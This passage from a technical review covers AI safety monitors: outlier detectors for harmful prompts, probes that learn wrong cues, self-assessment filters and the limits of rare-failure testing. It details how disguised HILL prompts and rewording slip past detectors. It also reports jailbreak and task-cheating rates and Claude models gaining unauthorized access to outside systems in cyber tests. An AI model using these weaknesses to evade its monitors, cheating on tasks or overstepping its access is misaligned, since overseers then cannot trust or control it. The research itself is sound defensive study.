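The table shows AUROC for distinguishing each of eight sets of harmful text from held-out prompts from the safe set. The "plain mixture" is a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to embeddings. The last column gives the best result among the trained safety classifiers and commercial moderation services.

| Harmful texts | T3, mixture | T3, one-class | Plain mixture | Best trained classifier |
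|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.728 | 0.921 |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.625 | 0.971 |
| AdvBench (requests) | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.274 | 0.891 |
| JailbreakBench (requests) | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.538 | 0.837 |
| HarmBench (requests) | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.416 | 0.889 |
| MaliciousInstruct (requests) | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.225 | 0.883 |
| BeaverTails (requests) | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.252 | 0.853 |
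| XSTest (requests) | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.230 | 0.842 |

T3 is excellent on tweets and AdvBench but mediocre on BeaverTails and XSTest, where DuoGuard, a small trained classifier, does much better.

The plain mixture did poorly throughout. On XSTest, a random harmful prompt looked more typical than a random safe one 77% of the time, which is an example of the density trap. Mahalanobis distance did no better on the benchmarks, with AUROCs from 0.22 to 0.73. It reached 0.944 in a separate demonstration with 2,000 toxic texts, so results on one pair of datasets evidently do little to predict results on another.

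Ganguly and colleagues also report an error rate, which they define as the share of safe prompts that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. The published figures seem to be the reverse, the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it lets through 95% of safe ones. For example, the rate is 4.35% in one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, which matches two of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. Lower is better under either definition. T3's one-class version had an error rate of 2.0% on OffensEval and about 88% on both BeaverTails and XSTest.

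This measure put some of the methods compared with T3 at a disadvantage. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, normally outputs a label, which has no threshold to adjust. When Ganguly and colleagues used the probability behind the label instead, its AUROC on OffensEval rose from 0.60 to 0.82.

T3's results also depend on the encoder. In a repeat of the OffensEval test with a much larger encoder, the one-class version's error rate was 41%.

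### One prompt at a time

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch, which affects what the results mean for a rare attack. Suppose k is 5 and a batch contains one harmful prompt and 999 ordinary ones. The ball around the harmful prompt has to grow until it reaches five ordinary prompts. T3's stored safe prompts come from the same distribution as the ordinary ones, so the ball will also hold about five in every 1,000 of them. The expected recall is therefore 5 / 1,000, or k divided by the batch size, which is the same value that Ganguly and colleagues derive for a safe prompt.

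This is true however far the harmful prompt is from safe use, because a more distant prompt gets a larger ball. Recall and coverage therefore give T3 no information about a lone harmful prompt in ordinary traffic.

They are very informative when a batch contains many similar attacks. AdvBench has 520 similarly worded harmful requests, so each has close neighbors among the others. The ball around each one is therefore small and may contain no safe prompts. In effect, T3 detects a cluster of similar prompts that the safe set lacks.

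Ganguly and colleagues measured how much these two features contribute. With all four features, the error rate on several test sets was about 1% to 2%. With only precision and density, which compare a prompt with the stored safe set and ignore the batch, it rose to about 20% to 35%, though AUROC stayed near 0.95 or above. The higher error rates probably better indicate how T3 would handle a single unusual attack.

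Expected recall also depends on batch size. For a safe prompt, it is 0.00025 in a batch of 20,000 but 0.16 in a batch of 32, so a developer would have to fit T3 with batches of the size used in deployment. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 in batches of 32 inside a system that serves a language model, checking responses every 20 tokens. This slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%, but the test did not measure detection.

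### Harm or style

The safe set consists of instructions, while OffensEval and several other harmful sets consist of tweets or comments. A detector could do well on them by recognizing only that a text isn't an instruction to a chatbot. The obvious control is a set of harmless tweets, but Ganguly and colleagues compared the harmful tweets with held-out instructions.

Their tests in other languages have the same gap. T3, fitted to general-purpose safe prompts, had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues infer that harm has a similar geometric signature in every language. But a detector that flags unfamiliar text could also produce such consistent results, and only testing T3 on harmless prompts in each language could rule that out.

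Two other choices suggest that T3 partly measures how unusual a text is. For WildGuardMix, a set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including those labelled harmless. In another demonstration, the safe set contained only mathematics problems, and nearly all the detectors separated them almost perfectly from texts about philosophy, literature and cooking. That is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on topic, but those other texts aren't dangerous.

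Style can't fully explain T3's results, because T3 also does well on OR-Bench, where the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark and the safe ones sound risky. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on another 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. Its AUROC was 0.911 with the mixture and 0.934 with the one-class model, compared with 0.891 for Llama Guard 3.

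Llama Guard 3 had the lowest error rate, at 14.8%, compared with 22.2% and 25.2% for the two versions of T3. The errors could be false alarms, as Ganguly and colleagues describe them, in which case T3 blocks more safe prompts, or misses, in which case it lets more toxic prompts through. T3 had the higher error rates even though it had thousands of safe examples of the kind of prompt it would classify.

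### When harm looks ordinary

The main objection to this approach is that unusual and harmful are different properties. A request for dangerous instructions can look like a chemistry student's question and go unflagged, while a harmless use that nobody anticipated gets flagged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* similarly argues that, for neural networks in general, people should judge a monitor by how well it catches a model's mistakes, which is a different task from catching unfamiliar inputs.

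Ganguly and colleagues accept part of this. They tested T3 on HH-RLHF, treating the responses that judges preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No detector did much better than chance, because the two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words and the preferred ones also contain toxic text. They conclude that their approach works when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions and fails when the regions overlap. They add that trained classifiers also fail when their training data differ from the text they are used on, and suggest passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent.

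They also argue that disguise is harder than the objection assumes. HILL is an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from someone who wants to learn. After fitting to 1,250 safe prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 HILL prompts. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because all 46 came from one method of rewriting, which may have left a recognizable style, and the test included no harmless questions rewritten in the same way.

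Another option is to look at what the model writes. *PROOD* (Tint) scores each prompt together with its response, because a prompt that seems harmless may still produce a revealing answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that disguised prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts, but that the activations drift toward a harmful region as the model replies. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B, but it took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

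TrajGuard tracks the Mahalanobis distance to the center of the harmless region minus the distance to the center of the harmful one. If a smoothed version of this difference stays high for three tokens, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the text so far is unsafe. In tests with 12 kinds of attack on four models, TrajGuard stopped about 95% of attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1.5%. Liu and colleagues added the judge because being near the harmful region doesn't make a text malicious. They also needed 10,000 malicious instructions to locate that region, so TrajGuard doesn't learn from safe examples alone.

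### When harmless use looks unusual

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the detection of unfamiliar harms more directly in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, though with simpler detectors than T3. They trained a classifier on about 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. They then tested whether measures of unusualness helped the classifier catch those seven.

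One measure was the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's activations from those of safe conversations. The other was perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text's words low probabilities. Feng and colleagues added each measure to the classifier's score, giving it the largest weight that did not reduce the number of familiar harms caught. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, including the share of harmless conversations flagged after translation into Swahili.

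| Detector | Average over seven new failures caught | Jailbreaks caught | Insecure code caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

The average gain of about seven percentage points is modest but worth having. In another model family, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a classifier used alone that had about 20 times as many parameters. But no combination caught even a tenth of the cases of insecure code or of lying about software commands. Perplexity is also diluted in long conversations, because it is an average over words.

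The objection is serious, because adding Mahalanobis distance made the detector flag nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili, a language it hadn't seen. But after Feng and colleagues added just 20 Swahili conversations to the examples of safe use, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the detector still caught 44.8% of the new failures.

So developers can easily correct this kind of false alarm once they notice it. But they now have to keep a list of harmless uses instead of a list of harms, and someone has to check that each addition is harmless. That may be easier, since users can complain about false alarms, while a missed attack may go unnoticed.

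### Which differences count

A detector fitted only to safe texts also cannot learn which differences indicate harm. In the Gaussian with 1,024 coordinates, suppose harmful texts differ from safe ones by five standard deviations on a single coordinate. A probe that uses only that coordinate has an AUROC above 0.999. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of 0.65, because it sums over all the coordinates, which dilutes the harm much as averaging over words does. The average distance from the mean rises only from 32.0 to 32.4, since the other 1,023 coordinates contribute almost all of it.

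Li and colleagues found this problem in image classifiers. Using examples of the unfamiliar images to choose which features to measure raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect. Sometimes the features contained no useful difference. A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart had learned little that separates cats from dogs, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

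*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) builds a detector from a language model's activations using only safe prompts. It finds the direction along which the activations of 200 safe prompts vary most, then scores each new prompt by the angle between that direction and the prompt's activations. It flags both unusually small and unusually large angles. Both checks were needed, because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one family of Qwen models and smaller angles in another.

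Across six small models, AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.964 for separating AdvBench prompts from ordinary instructions, and was 1.000 for separating them from harmless prompts that merely sound aggressive. But the harmful prompts' angles were several times less spread out than the safe prompts' angles. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because AdvBench requests share a sentence template. If so, the tight cluster reflects the prompts' style rather than their harmfulness, and the high AUROC may not carry over to harmful prompts with more varied wording. Llorente-Saguer also used the harmful test prompts to choose which layer of each model to measure.

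*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) instead compares each prompt with about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious labelled examples. The score is the share of the prompt's nearest neighbors that are malicious, averaged over a range of layers. The labels give the detector information about which differences matter, but it now catches an unfamiliar attack only if the attack resembles a known one more than it resembles ordinary use.

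Even with labels, the threshold didn't transfer well between models. When Azov and colleagues applied settings chosen on other models to Gemma 4 E2B, F1 on text was 0.62, and adjusting only the threshold raised it to 0.79.

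## Whether rare failure types are in fact lost in training and testing

The arguments for separate models, for limits on the worst outcomes and for models of safe behavior all assume that ordinary training and testing lose rare types of failure. The best evidence that this happens comes from medical imaging. A radiologist can go back to a set of X-rays, label subgroups that the original labels left out, and count a classifier's mistakes in each. Language models are harder to check this way because nobody has a complete list of the ways they fail.

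### Hidden groups in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subgroups that affect how well a classifier works. In three X-ray tasks, they found performance differences of up to 20% on subgroups that matter to doctors.

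The most worrying case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.87, which matched earlier published results. But a radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, even though an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

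| Task | Subgroup | Share of positive cases | Result for subgroup | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | No chest drain | 20% | AUROC 0.77 | AUROC 0.87 |
| Hip fracture | Cervical | 13% | 91.1% caught | 98.1% caught |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | 90.0% caught | 98.1% caught |
| Hip fracture | Subtrochanteric | 5% | 95.7% caught | 98.1% caught |
| Abnormal limb | Metal hardware | 11% | AUROC 0.98 | AUROC 0.91 |
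| Abnormal limb | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUROC 0.76 | AUROC 0.91 |

Rarity alone doesn't explain these results. Metal hardware, such as screws and plates, is uncommon but easy to see, and the classifier did better on it than on abnormal limbs in general. Degenerative joint disease was the most common subgroup, but the classifier did worst on it, probably because its signs are subtle and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

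The averages still hid how unevenly the misses were spread across fracture types. The hip classifier missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about seven of the missed fractures were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of all fractures.

A classifier can do badly on a group of examples because the group, though large enough to learn from, counts for too little in the average loss. The training data may also contain too few examples of the group, or none. Or the group may look so much like the other class that no classifier could do well on it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers, so they could not measure how much each cause contributed. The simplest way to test whether averaging is the cause is to retrain on the same data with more weight on the group and see whether its results improve sharply.

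### How training can ignore a rare group

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) made this comparison and also proved that averaging can cause almost all of the problem.

Suppose a filter takes two measurements of each prompt. Bluntness is +10 for blunt wording and -10 for polite wording. Danger is +1 for a dangerous request and -1 for a safe one. In 99% of the training data the dangerous requests are blunt and the safe ones polite, and in the remaining 1% the dangerous requests are polite and the safe ones blunt. The filter multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and blocks the prompt if the total is above zero.

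This filter could classify every prompt correctly by ignoring bluntness. But developers usually add regularization, a penalty on large weights, which here is proportional to the sum of their squares. To reach a total of 5, the filter needs a weight of 0.5 on bluntness or 5 on danger, so relying on danger incurs a penalty 100 times as large. Training on the average loss therefore favors bluntness. For any fixed penalty strength, once the exceptions are rare enough, the filter gives a polite but dangerous request a negative total and lets it through.

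Group-robust training minimizes the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss. If a filter relied on bluntness to detect dangerous requests, polite dangerous requests would have the largest loss, so training would reduce the weight on bluntness to zero.

Sohoni and colleagues consider two classes, each containing a rare subgroup with share a and a common one with share 1 - a. Every subgroup is a Gaussian. They show that for some distributions of this kind, as a approaches 0:

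accuracy on the worst subgroup, average-loss training: at most of order a

accuracy on the worst subgroup, group-robust training: 1 minus a term of order a

"Of order a" means no more than some constant times a. If the constant were 5, accuracy on the rare subgroup would be at most 5% when it makes up 1% of its class, and at most 0.5% when it makes up 0.1%. Random guessing would be right half the time. The classifier does worse because it has learned a cue that predicts the wrong class for this subgroup.

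The result holds for linear classifiers trained with a regularized logistic loss, and it shows that such distributions exist but not that they are common. A large neural network can learn new features and often fits nearly every training example, so it may avoid the problem. The result is most relevant to linear probes, which developers train on fixed activations and usually regularize.

Sohoni and colleagues also give a reason for optimism about finding such groups. A classifier must treat two subgroups identically if their activations are identical, so a large gap in accuracy means that the activations differ. The larger the gap, the easier the groups are to tell apart.

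### Finding the groups and retraining

Their method, George, uses this fact to look for groups that nobody has labeled. It has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, take the activations from its second-to-last layer, and cluster the examples within each class.
2. Train a new classifier to minimize the average loss of whichever cluster has the highest.

K-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Sohoni and colleagues therefore divided the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and discarded the ones that did not look distinct. The table compares their method, George, with ordinary training and with group-robust training that uses the true groups. The first two rows give accuracy on the worst group, and the last gives AUROC.

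| Task | Difficult group | Ordinary | George | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair or not | Men, 6% of blond faces | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Digit below 5 or not | 8s, 1.2% of their class | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Skin cancer or not | Harmless lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

The hair result is strong evidence that averaging loses rare failure types. The photographs were the same in every column, but using group information more than doubled accuracy on the worst group, while overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.8%.

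The skin failures seem more likely to come from the difficulty of the task itself. Even training with the true groups did not improve the results, and doctors had also needed a biopsy to diagnose these lesions. The failure of one training method suggests that giving these lesions more weight would not help, though it doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

The digits are a counterexample. Sohoni and colleagues removed 95% of the 8s, which reduced both their share and their number, yet a model trained in the ordinary way still classified about 94% of the worst group correctly. The 8s presumably don't share a misleading cue with the digits below 5, whereas short hair might link blond men to people who aren't blond.

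George did poorly on the faces because it did not isolate blond men. They made up only 14% of the cluster that matched them best. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered activations from a large pretrained image network, that figure rose to 93% and accuracy on the worst group rose to 87.3%, close to the result with true labels. But the pretrained network did worse than the default method on the other tasks, so a developer can't know in advance which activations will reveal the group that matters.

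Clusters can also improve testing without retraining. With ordinary training, accuracy on the hair task was 95.7% overall but 56.7% in the worst cluster. Accuracy for the true worst group was even lower, but a developer would have seen from the cluster that there was a problem.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested this use on chest X-rays and skin lesions. They fitted a mixture model with 15 groups to each set of images. Accuracy was around 90% in most of the X-ray groups but below 60% in some, and dividing patients by 20 recorded attributes, such as age and sex, did not reveal gaps that large. When they added artificial marks to X-rays so that they knew the cause of the errors, the groups' accuracies were close to the true ones.

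Their most dramatic figure, 5% accuracy in one group of 738 skin lesions, is less convincing. The mixture model uses the classifier's predictions as well as the images, so it can group lesions together because the classifier called them malignant. Only 17 of the 738 were malignant, so if the model grouped them that way, accuracy would be low whatever else the lesions had in common.

### Safety filters and the models they protect

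Safety filters for language models show performance gaps of a similar size. Llama Guard 2 does better on some categories of harm than on others, and the Gemini probe's performance varies by kind of attack. The cause is not clear from either result, because the researchers did not retrain the filters with more weight on the weak categories.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specializes in them, includes more recent results by type of hazard, covering models released in November 2026. Jailbreaks got OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons in 1.4% of attempts and with biological weapons in 2.9%, and the model cheated on 0.8% of ordinary tasks. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%. Cheating was the least frequent of these failures in Astra and the most frequent in Neon. An average of the three rates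 would show that Astra fails less often but hide that the gap is widest for cheating, where Neon's rate is ten times Astra's.

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of variation in the content of harmful answers. They scored outputs from 23 models in 15 categories, combining an automatic grade with how often a judge found the output more harmful than other models' outputs. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 on helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 on copyright. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanizing language. Comparing models with each other partly corrects for some categories being easier to write about, so at least some of the variation probably comes from the models.

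Both sources give good evidence that overall scores hide differences between types of harm. But these types are well known, and developers train against them and test for them by name. The figures don't show what happens to a rare type that has no name, or whether averaging during training caused the differences.

### Probes that learn the wrong cue

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, come closer to identifying a cause. They trained probes on the activations of seven models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

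On new sets of harmful prompts, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%, and using larger models did not help. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B classified 99.4% of familiar prompts correctly but only 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful requests. The probes still recognized 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts because they labeled most prompts harmless.

Accuracy of almost zero is much worse than guessing, as in the example of the polite but dangerous request, and the likely explanation is similar. The harmless training prompts were mostly instructions, and one of the harmful sets consisted of questions, so a probe could do well by learning to tell questions from instructions. AdvBench's requests are instructions, so such a probe would classify them as harmless.

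Wang and colleagues tested the role of wording directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

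A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, with most accuracies above 95%. High accuracy on such data is therefore poor evidence that a probe recognizes harm.

This loss comes from missing data. The training data contained almost no harmful prompts phrased like the harmless ones, so the share a in Sohoni and colleagues' result was close to zero. Group-robust training gives more weight to a group's examples, so it can't help a group that has none. More varied training data would probably help, just as 20 Swahili conversations corrected most of the false alarms in Feng and colleagues' detector.

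The experiments also have little to do with rare types of harm. The unfamiliar test sets covered much the same topics as the training sets, and the probes failed on them anyway. If a change of phrasing can make a probe fail, a developer can't assume that it will generalize to a new kind of harm. But a separate probe for each kind might not do better, because each could also learn a wrong cue.

### When a filter catches types it was not trained on

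The strongest counterevidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. The system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The system also records the type of harm and its priority separately instead of merging them into one score.

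Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Severe cases were therefore more likely to be caught than mild ones, whereas one might fear that an average would hide them.

However, the percentages depend on the stronger classifier, because a harmful conversation that both systems overlook doesn't count as a miss. A false-positive rate of 1% also means many false alarms if harm is rare. If 1,000 in a million conversations are harmful, the system would correctly flag about 780 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

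*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment, then tested the system on the type it had removed. The share of violations the system caught barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. The article also reports that the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false positive rate.

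This is strong evidence against the idea that a filter always misses failure types it was not trained on. But the missing types were not new to Claude, because a large language model is trained on a great deal of text about fraud and hacking before any safety training. It only has to apply what it learned from that text. Unfamiliar failures are a harder test, and Feng and colleagues' much smaller classifier missed most of the failures left out of its training data.

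Claude learned to assess conversations by imitating a stronger model, so it probably shares that model's blind spots. A model that deceives its users could also give a false assessment of the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. According to the Chinese article, one investigation found that a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Such misuse is rare when counted by customer but not when counted by conversation. Anthropic groups the flags by customer every night, so a problem concentrated in one customer is visible even when it barely changes the overall rate.

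### Safety training that stays narrow

Besides using filters, developers train models to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on older Claude models. When they trained a model on cases like those in a safety test, its score on that test improved, but its behavior in separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test would have concluded that the model was safer.

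Other training did carry over. After Kutasov and colleagues taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. The models could evidently learn the more general lesson, so the narrow result was not inevitable.

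In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey nevertheless describes poor generalization as common. Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in a narrow range of situations.

Both accounts concern training that reaches some situations and not others, so they support the worry that a model can do well on average on one set of cases and still fail elsewhere. They don't show that averaging caused those failures. To isolate averaging, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same data, once on the average loss and once with more weight on a known rare type, as Sohoni and colleagues did with photographs. They could then vary the share of the rare type while keeping the number of examples constant. None of the experiments on language models described here did this. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect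 of wording, and Anthropic's experiment with fraud and cyberattacks isolated the effect of removing a type. Comparisons by category, such as Gray Swan's, can't show whether failures come from averaging, from missing data, or from a type of harm that is harder to prevent.

### Failures that tests don't reach

Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. If those tests omit a type of failure, no method of combining the scores will reveal it.

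Even if the tests include it, they may be too few. If a failure occurs independently in one response in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is

1 - 0.9999^n

If a failure occurs in one in 10,000 responses on average, a test needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A test with 1,000 responses has a chance of less than 10%. Conversely, a developer who sees no failures in 30,000 responses can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000, but only for the mix of prompts in the test. To reach the same confidence separately for each of the 57 subcategories of harm in Ma and colleagues' list, a developer would need about 1.7 million responses.

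Seeing a type of failure once is also much easier than measuring how often a filter misses it. If a filter misses five of 20 examples of a rare type, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 9% to 49%.

A severe failure can be far rarer than one in 10,000. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the scan had missed.

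Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. If each of the four incidents occupied one transcript, a random sample would have needed more than half of the 481 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Anthropic instead selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access and had Claude review them. That search was practical because Anthropic already knew what kind of failure it was looking for. It could have missed a different kind that didn't involve internet access.

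Developers also use language models to write tests, which makes it practical to produce many tests but doesn't guarantee variety. If training rewards a test generator for every attack that works, the generator tends to repeat attacks that worked before. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 generated tests use one kind of attack. Even if the other ten all use a second kind, on which the model fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing a failure in those ten is only about 40%. One way to counter this is Zhao and colleagues' training method, which penalizes a generator for neglecting any kind of bad response.

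Ma and colleagues built a collection of more than 80,000 harmful outputs, designed to avoid repetition, and grouped the outputs into 131 themes. More capable models tended to produce a wider range of harmful content (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation between capability and average harmfulness was weaker, at 0.35, and could have been due to chance. A fixed list of tests may therefore cover a shrinking share of what new models can do, even if average severity barely changes. But people chose the collection's 15 categories in advance, so it may still miss types of harm outside them.

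Reward models have similar gaps. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, used a reward model's own scores to search for responses that it misjudged. They then corrected the scores and retrained the model, adding examples based on only 5% of the original comparisons. The new reward models were less easily misled by changes such as extra length or misspelled words, and did about as well as before on ordinary responses. The search was clearly better than simpler methods at finding good responses with low scores, but no better at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the dangerous ones. The tests also changed only how harmful text looked, not the kind of harm it described.

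### Forecasting what a small test can't show

Jones and colleagues offer a way to estimate the risk of bad answers across more queries than a test includes. They give each query its own probability of producing a bad answer. For a specific bad answer, a developer can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear. The developer can then measure how the highest probability grows with the number of queries and extend the trend.

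Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^-4, so the bad answer would almost certainly never appear in the small test. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 7% for the worst in a million.

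Jones and colleagues successfully forecast several kinds of bad behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. This makes a small test much more informative about rare failures of kinds the developer can already describe.

The forecast is less useful for a distinct type of failure, because it assumes that the worst queries in deployment follow the same trend as the worst queries in the sample. Sornette and Ouillon call extreme events that depart from such a trend "dragon-kings". If a separate mechanism causes failures on one query in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a query, and the trend among the other queries doesn't reveal the mechanism.

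## Whether mixture models do better than a single summary

A mixture model could give a rare type of failure its own component, so that the failure isn't lost in an average. But a mixture has more to estimate than a single summary, and it requires a method for choosing which component applies to each case. Mixtures usually did better than single summaries in studies of steering, deception detection and reward modeling. However, many of these studies gave the mixtures extra information or scored them by whichever component did best on the test, and the studies provide little evidence about rare failures.

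### Steering with clusters

Steering by the difference of means moves every activation by the same vector, which suits harmful activations only if they are a shifted copy of the safe ones. In March 2026, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, proposed a method called CHaRS that models each group as a mixture of clusters. To make a model's output less toxic, it works in three steps:

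1. Divide the activations of toxic texts into clusters with k-means, and do the same for non-toxic texts.
2. Pair the toxic clusters with the non-toxic ones by optimal transport, which gives each toxic cluster its own shift.
3. While the model runs, move each activation by a weighted average of these shifts, with more weight on the toxic clusters nearest to it.

Optimal transport pairs the clusters as if each toxic cluster were a pile of sand and each non-toxic cluster a hole, with just enough sand to fill all the holes. A plan specifies how much sand goes from each pile to each hole. The best plan minimizes the amount of sand multiplied by the squared distance it travels, summed over all the moves. If one pile fills several holes, the cluster's target is their average position, weighted by how much of its sand each one receives. The shift runs from the cluster's center to that target. CHaRS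 also favors plans that spread each pile across more holes, which makes the pairing less sharp but quicker to compute.

Suppose 80% of toxic texts are insults centered at (10, 0) and 20% are threats centered at (0, 10), while 60% of non-toxic texts are at (4, 0) and 40% at (0, 4). The plan with the least total movement sends all the threats to (0, 4), a shift of (0, -6). It sends three quarters of the insults to (4, 0) and the rest to (0, 4), so their average target is (3, 1) and their average shift is (-7, 1). The difference of means, (-5.6, -0.4), would move a typical threat to (-5.6, 9.6), which is farther from both non-toxic clusters than where it started.

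Abdullaev and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text to compare CHaRS with Linear-AcT, which shifts and rescales each coordinate of the activations separately. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a trained classifier and a language model each labeled toxic.

| Model | Judged by | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
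| Gemma 2 2B | Language model | 10.77% | 4.60% | 3.63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Classifier | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Language model | 14.60% | 7.73% | 4.80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifier | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Language model | 10.27% | 6.10% | 4.97% |

CHaRS's gains on Llama and Qwen are substantial. On Gemma, the classifier's figures differ by only one or two texts in a thousand, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about a percentage point more with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT. CHaRS also did somewhat better than the other methods in most of the other safety tests. But the toxicity tests did not include the difference of means, the obvious single-summary method to compare it with.

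### When the clusters add nothing

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, October 2026) made that comparison and proved an identity that helps explain the result. The average of the cluster shifts, each weighted by the size of its toxic cluster, always equals the difference of means.

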